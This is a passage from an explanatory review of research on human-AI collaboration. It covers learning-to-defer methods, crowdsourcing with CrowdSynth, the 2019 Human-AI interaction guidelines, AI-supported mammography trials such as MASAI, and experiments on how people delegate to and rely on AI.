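Other studies by the group confirmed that alerts are common and can be harmful. In a laboratory experiment, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages disrupted work, especially fast searches through a list (*Notification, Disruption, and Memory*, 2001). Iqbal and Horvitz recorded 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks and counted about four email alerts and three instant-message alerts per person per hour (*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, 2007).

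In *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz found that people didn't want software to suppress most alerts. They recorded 20 employees for a week with email alerts on and a week with them off. During the second week, 12 people opened their email program less often, by about 41% on average. The other eight opened it more than twice as often, apparently to check for messages that an alert would have told them about. Of the 18 people who said afterwards whether they wanted their alerts back, 17 did. One of the 17 reported being more productive without alerts but liking to keep up with new mail.

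The study recruited only people who already had alerts switched on, so it probably overstates how popular alerts are. Still, it shows why a program can't infer willingness from lost time alone. Most alerts didn't make people switch tasks immediately, and people valued knowing what had arrived even when they ignored it. Nearly all of them wanted to keep the alerts, which a program that counted only minutes of disruption would have removed.

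### Splitting a problem into parts

VoiceDialer and an operator handled calls separately, with one replacing the other. In his 2007 essay on mixed-initiative interaction, Horvitz described a more ambitious arrangement in which a program would recognise a problem it could help with, break it into smaller problems, and work out which suit the computer and which suit the person. The two might work at the same time or in turn, and the program would help to combine the results.

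For the meeting with the unhappy client, the assistant could find the free times in both calendars while the manager decides how to apologise. But these tasks affect each other. If the only free time is on Friday, the assistant should tell her before she finishes writing the apology, because she may need to change it or may want to cancel something else to make room on Monday.

Horvitz thought this would require grounding, the process by which people make sure they understand each other well enough to continue. He imagined a light on the screen that would be green while the program understood the user, yellow if it was becoming confused and red if the collaboration was failing. He also proposed programs that would listen to pilots and air traffic controllers and warn them of misunderstandings like those behind the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The essay describes research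 goals but doesn't give a method for dividing a problem or evidence that a program could do it well.

### Sorting galaxies with fewer votes

A study of image labelling gave a precise method for a much simpler division of work. Galaxy Zoo, a science project, asks volunteers to classify objects in pictures from a sky survey, for example as elliptical galaxies or clockwise spirals. By 2012 it had collected over 34 million votes on 886,000 galaxies. Software had also measured 453 features of each image. Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, built a prototype called CrowdSynth that used both the votes and the features, and tried to ask for votes only where they would help.

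CrowdSynth estimates the probability of each answer from the image features, the votes so far and the records of the people who cast them. It also predicts how the next volunteer will vote. It uses both to calculate the value of information, which is how much another vote is expected to improve the final answer, minus the cost of asking for it.

This calculation can go badly wrong if the program considers only one vote at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a galaxy a 90% chance of being elliptical and a 10% chance of being spiral. Volunteers are right 80% of the time, a correct final answer is worth $1 and a vote costs 1 cent. After one vote for "spiral", "elliptical" would still be more likely (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so a single vote can't change the answer and seems worthless. Two votes for "spiral" would change it (0.064 against 0.036), which raises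 the overall chance of a correct answer by 0.028 and is therefore worth 2.8 cents. The program needs the second vote only if the first is for "spiral", so the expected cost is about 1.3 cents and asking is worthwhile.

For some real galaxies, even ten identical votes in a row weren't enough to change the program's answer. There are too many possible sequences of votes to check, so CrowdSynth simulates a sample of them to the end and uses the results to estimate the value of collecting more votes.

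Kamar and colleagues tested this on 1,000 galaxies with 44,350 recorded votes. The best version reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as a system that used all of them. But when they set the cost of a vote high, no version did better than relying on the image features alone.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the volunteers' own final verdict. The researchers counted a class as correct if at least 80% of the volunteers chose it, and otherwise counted "undecidable" as correct. Experts agree with such verdicts in more than 90% of cases, so the standard is reasonable but not perfect. The combination matched the result of using every vote but didn't surpass it, so the main gain was saved effort.

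The study also treated volunteers as workers for hire, with a fixed price per vote and no preferences about which images they saw. In practice, they are unpaid and can leave whenever they like. Zooniverse, the organisation that runs Galaxy Zoo, warned in its blog post *Optimizing for interest: Why people aren't machines* (2013) that sending people only the images that need them is less simple than it sounds. If the software keeps all the clear, beautiful spirals and gives volunteers the faint smudges, some may lose interest. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they would be left with whatever the machine couldn't do. In *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, Segal, Kamar and colleagues later studied how AI helpers could increase a project's capacity while keeping its volunteers motivated.

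### The guidelines of 2019

Twenty years after the twelve principles, Horvitz and a dozen co-authors published a new list in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). They collected 168 recommendations from research papers, articles and industry, and reduced them to 20 guidelines. Eleven members of the team then looked for examples of each guideline in 13 products and features. As a result, they merged, split and dropped some guidelines, leaving 18.

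Next, 49 people with experience in interface design or research each examined a feature of one of 20 popular products, including navigation apps, voice assistants and online shops. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. The guideline on explaining the AI's behaviour was one of the most frequently broken, because participants could often see where an explanation would help but couldn't find one. Finally, the team reworded nine guidelines that had caused confusion, and 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

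These guidelines received more testing than the 1999 principles, but the testing covered only whether designers understood them and could apply them to many products. Nobody measured whether people work better with products that follow them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page now offers teams a workbook for choosing which guidelines to apply.

Amershi and colleagues say that eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to Horvitz's principles. A comparison of the wording also gives eight.

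| Principle of 1999 | Closest guideline of 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1. Add real value through automation | None |
| 2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goal | 10. Scope services when in doubt |
| 3. Time services around the user's attention | 3. Time services based on context |
| 4. Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties | None |
| 5. Ask when an important doubt remains | 10. Scope services when in doubt |
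| 6. Let users start and stop the service easily | 7 and 8. Support efficient invocation and dismissal |
| 7. Limit the harm of poor guesses | 8 and 9. Support efficient dismissal and correction |
| 8. Match precision to certainty | 10. Scope services when in doubt |
| 9. Let users refine the results | 9. Support efficient correction |
| 10. Behave in socially appropriate ways | 5. Match relevant social norms |
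| 11. Remember recent interactions | 12. Remember recent interactions |
| 12. Keep learning by observing the user | 13. Learn from user behavior |

Most of the ten additions concern what users know about the AI and how far they can control it. Products should make clear what they can do, how often they make mistakes and why they did something. They should change cautiously, announce new features and let users set what the AI monitors. Another addition is to avoid reinforcing social biases. The additions are useful for oversight, which the 1999 list covered mainly through ways to stop or correct the program.

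The most important omission is principle 4, the basis of the rule for acting, asking or doing nothing. Amershi and colleagues left it out on purpose because they wanted guidelines that a designer could check by looking at the interface, and costs and benefits are weighed inside the model. Leaving it out makes the list easier to use but removes the method for settling conflicts between the other guidelines. Amershi and colleagues suggested that designers and model developers work on this together, for instance by having a product show several options until its model is good enough to act without asking.

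Deferral nearly disappeared too. The first draft had separate guidelines for telling users when to take control and for falling back on a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and merged both into guideline 10. As worded, that guideline applies when the AI is uncertain about the user's goals. Like the 1999 rule, it doesn't cover an assistant that is sure what the manager wants but would do it worse than she would. Guideline 2 comes closer. Designers who follow it show users how often the AI makes mistakes, but the manager still has to work out whether she would make fewer.

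## Systems that learn when to hand a case to a person (2018 to 2026)

Suppose that a model and a person can each classify two types of case, which arrive in equal numbers. The figures are invented.

| | Model is right | Person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 80% | 70% |
| Type B | 60% | 90% |

The model alone gets 70% of the cases right, and the person alone gets 80%. If the model takes the type A cases and the person takes the type B cases, together they get 85% right. This improvement over either one alone is called complementarity. A designer who compared only the averages would miss it, because the person looks better overall.

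The gain depends on sending each case to the right party. If the system sorts three-quarters of the cases correctly, the pair scores 80%, which is no better than the person alone, though she handles only half the cases. If it sorts every case wrongly, the pair scores 65%. Many researchers since Horvitz and Paek have trained the model and the sorting rule together.

### Why low confidence is not enough

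In the simplest method, the model hands a person the cases where its confidence is lowest. Facebook and other platforms moderate content in roughly this way, as Mozannar and Sontag note in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). An algorithm filters out the posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest.

This works in the example above because the model has lower confidence on type B cases and the person is good at them. But if the person got only 50% of type B right, the model's confidence on those cases would be just as low, and it would still hand them over. The pair would then score 65%, less than the model alone.

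*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed that deferring on low confidence amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case. In the paper's medical example, a model for detecting melanoma may be bad at recognising the kind that has no pigment, but it should keep those cases if the doctor is even worse at them. If the doctor knows some other illness very well, the model should hand those cases over even when it is fairly confident.

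### The learning-to-defer rule

Their alternative, which they named learning to defer, trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system:

team error = average over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's error + s × person's error]

Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model answers. Mozannar and Sontag worked out the best policy when all mistakes are equally bad. If the model answers, it should give the answer it considers most probable. The system should defer when

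P(person is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is everything the model can see about the case. For type A, 0.7 is less than 0.8, so the model answers. For type B, 0.9 is more than 0.6, so the system defers. This rule compares the two parties' skill on each case, which Horvitz's 1999 rule did not do.

A designer can also subtract a penalty for the person's time. If consulting her counts as a third of a mistake, the model should keep type B as well, because 0.9 − 0.33 is less than 0.6. The person may also have information the model lacks, such as something the patient told her. The system can learn from her past answers that she does well on certain cases, even without identifying the reason.

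Standard training methods can't minimise the team error directly, because they adjust a model in small steps and s jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The model divides a total score of 1 among all the answers, and its penalty on each training case is

−log(score of the right answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(score of "defer")

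Training thus raises the score of the right answer, and also the score of "defer" whenever the person was right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the optimal rule. In the example, the ideal scores for type A are 47% for the best answer and 41% for "defer", so the model answers. For type B they are 32% and 47%, so it defers.

A designer could instead train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, and then compare the two models' confidence. In theory this leads to the same rule, but a model with limited capacity can't fit every case well. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the person handles the larger group perfectly. A simple model trained on its own compromises between the groups and does badly on both. It should be trained to concentrate on the smaller group, because the person can handle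 the larger one.

In 200 simulated problems of this kind, training the model and the deferral rule together beat the separate method by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers also used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated person who recognised five of the categories perfectly. With 2,000 training images, joint training reached 70% accuracy and the separate method 62%. With all 50,000 images, joint training led by an average of about 1 point across simulated people of different ability. In a test on abusive tweets, the two methods did about equally well. Joint training therefore helps most when data or model capacity is scarce.

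The tweet test also showed that a good division of work can be unfair. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets in African-American English were flagged as abusive than other harmless tweets. The gap between the two rates was 0.23 for the model alone and 0.03 for a simulated person who was equally accurate on both groups. It rose to 0.45 when the separate method combined the model and the person, and joint training did not reduce it significantly.

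### Training a model around people's mistakes

In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) tested a similar idea on records of real human answers. They compared two ways of building a team. In the "fixed" version, they trained a model to be as accurate as possible on its own and then worked out when it should ask a person. In the "joint" version, they trained the model and the rule for when to ask together. Cases that the system will probably send to a person then have little influence on the model's training, so training concentrates on the cases the model will have to answer itself.

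One test used Galaxy Zoo, the volunteer project on which Kamar and Horvitz had earlier tested CrowdSynth. The system could ask for one volunteer's label, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers was treated as the correct answer. Wilder and colleagues measured total loss, meaning classification errors plus a penalty for each label requested. In the version that calculated the value of asking, as CrowdSynth did, joint training reduced the loss by an average of 39% for the simplest model and about 9% for larger ones.

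The other test was detecting breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists had examined 127 slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time had supplied the correct answers. Joint training cut the loss by 4.5% on average for the simplest model and by less than 2% for larger ones. Its advantage tended to grow when a missed cancer counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, because it then mattered more which mistakes the model avoided.

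Over 68% of the pathologists' errors were on just 10% of the slides, a group the researchers could identify from two features of the image. The fixed model was wrong on 29% of this group and the joint model on none. In exchange, the joint model made more mistakes on slides that the pathologists nearly always got right. The researchers wanted this trade-off, but the group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement from 29% to zero comes from roughly four slides.

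A model trained this way can perform poorly without a person to consult. For one class of galaxies, the joint model made more mistakes than the fixed model when each worked alone, but fewer when each could ask people. If a hospital trained a model to work with its pathologists and then ran it alone during a staff shortage, the model would have to handle the cases it had learned to leave to them.

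### People who differ and people who tire

The optimal rule requires an estimate of how well a particular person will do on a particular case, but few people have labelled the thousands of examples needed to make one. Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for only 5,000 images. They trained a model to predict when the person would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing records for another 50,000. The person alone was right 95.2% of the time. The person and the AI together were right 96.3% of the time, with the AI answering about half the images. Comparing separately trained models gave 95.1% accuracy, so that method saved the person work but didn't improve on the person's accuracy.

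The "person" in this test was an average of many annotators. A real system must also work with new people, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the case where the system has seen only a few examples of each person's work.

A person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at a workshop and correctly cleared 83% of the healthy cases early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues therefore built a deferral rule that accounts for the time and, in one version, for whether the person's recent answers were right.

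They simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real image annotators. Compared with a rule that ignored time, the new rule raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, but each annotator had given only 200 answers, too few to confirm the smallest gain. Most of the benefit came from learning how a person's accuracy usually changed during a session. Removing information about the person's current performance lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points, though that information was more useful when the person departed from their usual pattern.

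The system can check whether an expert is right only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending them because it estimates that she is tired, it can't detect when she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to find out. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor workers, and that a system that takes over from tired people reduces oversight just when its own mistakes may go unnoticed. They want experts to be able to override it.

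*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a person's accuracy as dependent on how much work she has already done, and sets an upper and a lower limit on her workload. The upper limit protects her from exhaustion, and the lower one could help her stay in practice, which Bainbridge's plant operators had trouble doing.

### Queues and one-sided feedback

A rule that compares only skill may send a person more cases than she can handle. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that answers questions and can send some of them to a queue for human experts. The model's confidence comes from generating several answers and counting how many agree. The system should defer when

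chance that the model is right < 1 − (cost of deferring ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Deferring a question takes the expert's time and delays later questions. If a wrong answer costs $10 and deferring costs $2 when the queue is empty, the system should defer whenever the model is less than 80% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the cost of deferring to $5, the threshold falls to 50%. VoiceDialer's transfer rule worked on the same principle, but it assumed that the program already had good estimates of its own chances of success.

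Saketos and colleagues had the system learn those estimates while in use, which is difficult because it gets data on whether the model was right only when an expert checks the answer. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level. There is a 22% chance that the first three answers the experts check will all be correct. A system that relies only on those results will estimate that the model is always right at that level, stop sending such cases to experts, and never get the data to correct its estimate.

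Their remedy is a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which rises as evidence accumulates. If the system expects 1,000 questions in all, their formula gives an estimate of only 5% after three correct answers out of three, and 74% after thirty out of thirty. The system therefore keeps asking until it has good reason to stop, unless the queue is too long. Saketos and colleagues proved that the total loss from having to learn this way grows much more slowly than the number of questions, and that no method could do much better in general. They assumed, however, that the experts are always right.

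Other researchers have relaxed that assumption. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system on experts whose accuracy and availability change over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns who is good at which tasks while respecting each party's capacity limit. These methods account for skill and availability but not willingness. Radiologists, like Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, may object to getting only the hard images.

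### Cases the person can't tell apart

In the work described so far, the system decides when to involve the person. With AI assistants, the person often decides what to hand over, and must do so before she knows everything about the task. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) examines what kind of assistant suits her if she won't check its work. She sees some facts about each case and the assistant sees others. Cases that look the same to her form a category, and she must hand over all of a category or none of it.

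In one of their examples, a user knows how much she wants an item, and her shopping agent knows the state of the market. The table combines it with a numerical example from the same work. Each row is a kind of purchase that the user can recognise, and each column is a market condition that only the agent can recognise. The entries under the markets are the most she should pay, in dollars, and all 16 cases are equally likely. A loss is the average squared difference between the price chosen and the right one.

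| Purchase | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | User's loss | General agent's loss | Specialised agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,049 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 4 |

The user's best choice is the average of each row, which is perfect for purchase 3 and poor for the others. The general agent chooses the average of each column, which makes it the best agent for working alone. The user sensibly gives it purchases 1, 2 and 4 and keeps purchase 3, which gives the team an average loss of 54.5. But the agent's prices are still too high, because its column averages include the $40 purchases that she never gives it.

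The specialised agent leaves purchase 3 out of its averages. Working alone, it does worse than the general agent, with an average loss of 268 against 202, but the team's loss falls to 5.3. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the difference in loss between a team using the best solo agent and a team using the best delegate can be arbitrarily large.

Finding the best delegate is hard because the designer must choose which of the user's categories the agent should handle, and each added category doubles the number of possible combinations. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve all large cases in a reasonable time. They also found efficient methods for some situations, such as when either party has only a few facts that the other lacks.

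A company might instead release a general agent, see what people use it for, retrain it on those uses and repeat. Each round improves the team, but the process can stop short of the best design. In one example, the user gives the first agent only one of her four categories. Retraining leads to an agent that handles two of them, while the best agent would handle a different one and behave almost the opposite way. But in simulations with simple relationships and many features, repeated retraining came close to the best result. A company that tried to maximize use of its agent could do worse, since the agent people use most isn't always the one that helps them most.

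The theory assumes that the user knows in which categories the agent outperforms her. Experiments on delegation can test whether people are able to judge this.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without signs of cancer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that programmes are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify which mammograms should get a second reader.

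The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
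| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports the detection rates and a 44% fall in the radiologists' reading workload. The other figures are the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

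The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI support leads to at most 20% more interval cancers.

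The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within about two years without AI. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial's results so far can't settle this, and they don't show whether fewer women died.

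MASAI's rule is also simpler than learning to defer. It uses a score that estimates how likely a woman is to have cancer, and it doesn't compare the software's skill with the radiologist's. At least one radiologist reads every scan, and the rule shifts human attention from scans that probably show nothing to those where a second opinion is more likely to matter. Because the radiologists also saw the software's marks, the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the triage. The marks seem the likelier reason for the extra cancers found, since most scans had fewer readers than before.

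When a hospital updates its software, a fixed cut-off may also send different women to a second reader without anyone having decided on the change. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past Norwegian scans. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer one gave it to 94%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had a single reader.

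Other trials divided the work differently. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did the AI alone. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 5.7 cancers per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across these trials and MASAI but advises against using it, because the trials had different research questions.

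The newest studies use AI to choose who gets a better test. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, software picked out women at high risk among those whose mammograms had looked clear. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower among women in this group who had an MRI scan than among those who didn't. This strongly supports scanning these women, but since all of them had high scores, the comparison doesn't show whether the software chose better than another method would have.

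Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. England is starting a three-year, £10 million trial with nearly 700,000 women, CNA reports in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

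## Experiments on how well people delegate (2019 to 2026)

Experiments suggest that people often misjudge how well an AI would do a task and how well they would do it themselves.

### Labelling pictures

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had online workers label photographs of animals and everyday objects with the help of an image classifier. Their 2019 working paper, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, reports that there were 100 photographs with ten possible labels each, and that the first experiment compared four arrangements.

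| Arrangement | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People label everything | 71.7% |
| People choose which pictures to hand to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI labels everything | 77.0% |
| The AI chooses which pictures to hand to people | 87.0% |

The people who could delegate knew how accurate the AI was on average, but they didn't see its answers. They earned 5 cents for every correct label, whether they or the AI supplied it, so they had no financial reason to keep a picture they couldn't identify. Yet they did worse than the AI alone, so they would have earned more by delegating every picture. They did better than people without an AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

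In the last arrangement, another group labeled all 100 pictures, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards. The AI's answer counted if it gave its best label at least a 71.7% chance of being right, which was people's average accuracy. Otherwise the person's answer counted. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. The average pair came close to the maximum of about 90%, which it would have reached if every picture had gone to whichever party could label it correctly.

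People and the AI each had only the other's average accuracy to go on, so the AI's main advantage was that it estimated its own accuracy better. Fügener and colleagues call this ability metaknowledge. The AI's scores implied that it would label 76.9% of the pictures correctly, and it got 77% right. People delegated reasonably well on the easier pictures, handing over more of them as difficulty increased. But on pictures that fewer than 70% of people could label, they delegated less than a fifth of the time, however hard the picture was.

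A second experiment, with 453 workers, tested whether people only needed a better rule for delegating. The workers rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. Without any advice, they were right on 87% of the pictures they rated 4 and kept, but on only 68% of those they rated 3 and kept. Since the AI averaged 77%, they should have kept the pictures they rated 4 and delegated the rest. When the researchers explained this rule, the share of pictures delegated rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. When the software applied the rule automatically, accuracy reached 77.5%, no clear improvement on the AI alone. The rule relied on the workers' certainty, but they felt about as sure of nearly impossible pictures as of moderately hard ones.

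Fügener and colleagues concluded that the workers were willing to use the AI, and the big rise in delegation supports this. But when any rating below 4 automatically handed the picture to the AI, people seem to have rated themselves more certain, perhaps to keep control.

To delegate well, the AI had to estimate its own accuracy well, because an overconfident assistant would keep cases it should hand over. Its estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers blurred the pictures. The AI's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but together they reached 63% with a suitable threshold.

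### Slow revisions

People also have to learn how good the AI is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this with 240 American adults and a simulated assistant. Each person did ten rounds each of spotting grammar errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. In every round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

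Bayes' rule gives how far each result should move that estimate if we know how firm the person's opinion is. Biswas and colleagues measured this by asking people at the start of each task what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Suppose the manager puts her assistant at 70% and says that one correct answer would raise this to about 73%. Her opinion is then as firm as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. A wrong answer would make that seven out of eleven, so her estimate should fall to 64%.

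People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would. If the manager did the same, she would end up at about 67%. After ten grammar rounds with three correct answers, Bayes' rule would lower her estimate from 70% to 50%, but she would lower it only to about 60%, twice the assistant's true accuracy.

The direction of this lag is more certain than its size. Many answers to the hypothetical questions were unusable, so the strictest analysis covered only 3,430 revisions from 7,200 rounds, though looser criteria gave similar results. Random error in the answers would also make people look more stubborn than they are.

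People's opinions of the assistant also carried over from one task to the next. If they rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, and it was a mistake in their experiment because the assistant's accuracies on the three tasks were unrelated. It may be sensible in ordinary life, where a manager whose assistant botches her travel plans has some reason to check its work on her calendar.

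People weighed their opinion of the assistant against their confidence in themselves when deciding whether to delegate. A 10-point increase in their opinion of the assistant was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. This suggests that people do compare their own skills with the assistant's, but their estimates of those skills lag behind the evidence.

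### Pairs against the better party

To measure how well people and AI usually do together, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They expressed the difference in each comparison as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. This put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on the same scale.

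On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, so there was no complementarity. The first figure will matter most to a hospital that cannot legally let software diagnose patients by itself, while the second will matter to a company that is free to choose either a person or AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that how well a person and an AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When the person was better, the pair outperformed both (an effect size of 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (an effect size of 0.54). They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People scored 55% alone at detecting fake hotel reviews and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own score. They scored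 81% alone at identifying birds and 90% with the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation may also contribute: the person had the final say in over 95% of the systems, and someone much weaker than the AI has far more chances to spoil its answer than to improve it. Comparing each pair with the higher of the person's and the AI's solo scores also makes pairs look slightly worse than they are, because the higher of two imprecise scores tends to be inflated by luck.

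Pairs also did worse when choosing from fixed options (−0.27) than when creating something such as a text or an image (+0.19), although the gain for creative work was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments came before today's leading language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since looked at generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). Their AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the results, and repeat the process as new studies appear. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

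The pattern was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse, by 0.35, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, since most experiments never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The figure doesn't show that pairs have got worse since 2023, because the margins of error overlap. Vaccaro and colleagues include only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so few can have tested the models people use in late 2026. If those models now beat people at more tasks, the 2024 results suggest that adding a person will more often reduce performance, at least where the person has the final say.

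### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong answers and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. Average scores can't separate the two, since the same person may do both.

One way to measure over-reliance is to give people an AI for a task it can't do. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others did this with business consultants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that, on a task beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution than those without AI. The comparison matters because the task might have been too hard for everyone. A 2021 study by Ekaterina Jussupow and others, which Yao also cites, found that incorrect AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice, among both novice physicians and experienced radiologists.

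The best example of under-reliance is a 2024 trial that Horvitz co-authored. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

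The physicians who had the model thus barely benefited from it, even though it was far better at diagnosis than they were. Some probably dismissed good advice, but others may never have received it, because their questions were less complete than the researchers'. These two failures need different remedies, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a later trial, tested a different procedure in which 70 clinicians and an AI each made their own diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for those with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than the pairs. The new procedure brought clinicians' scores closer to the AI's, but there was no evidence that their input improved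 on the AI alone.

In September 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no clear difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone. The simulation was too small to show which did better. The assisted physicians' odds of a correct result could plausibly have been anywhere from less than half to more than three times the AI's odds.

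### Explanations, confidence, feedback and training

Designers often try to correct both errors by explaining the AI's answer or stating how confident the AI is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a detectable difference to how well people and AI performed together.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, thought that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included any feedback. When people got explanations without feedback, pairs scored 0.31 below the better of the person or the AI working alone. With both, pairs scored 0.30 above, although this estimate rests on 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes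 zero. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people find out afterwards that it was wrong.

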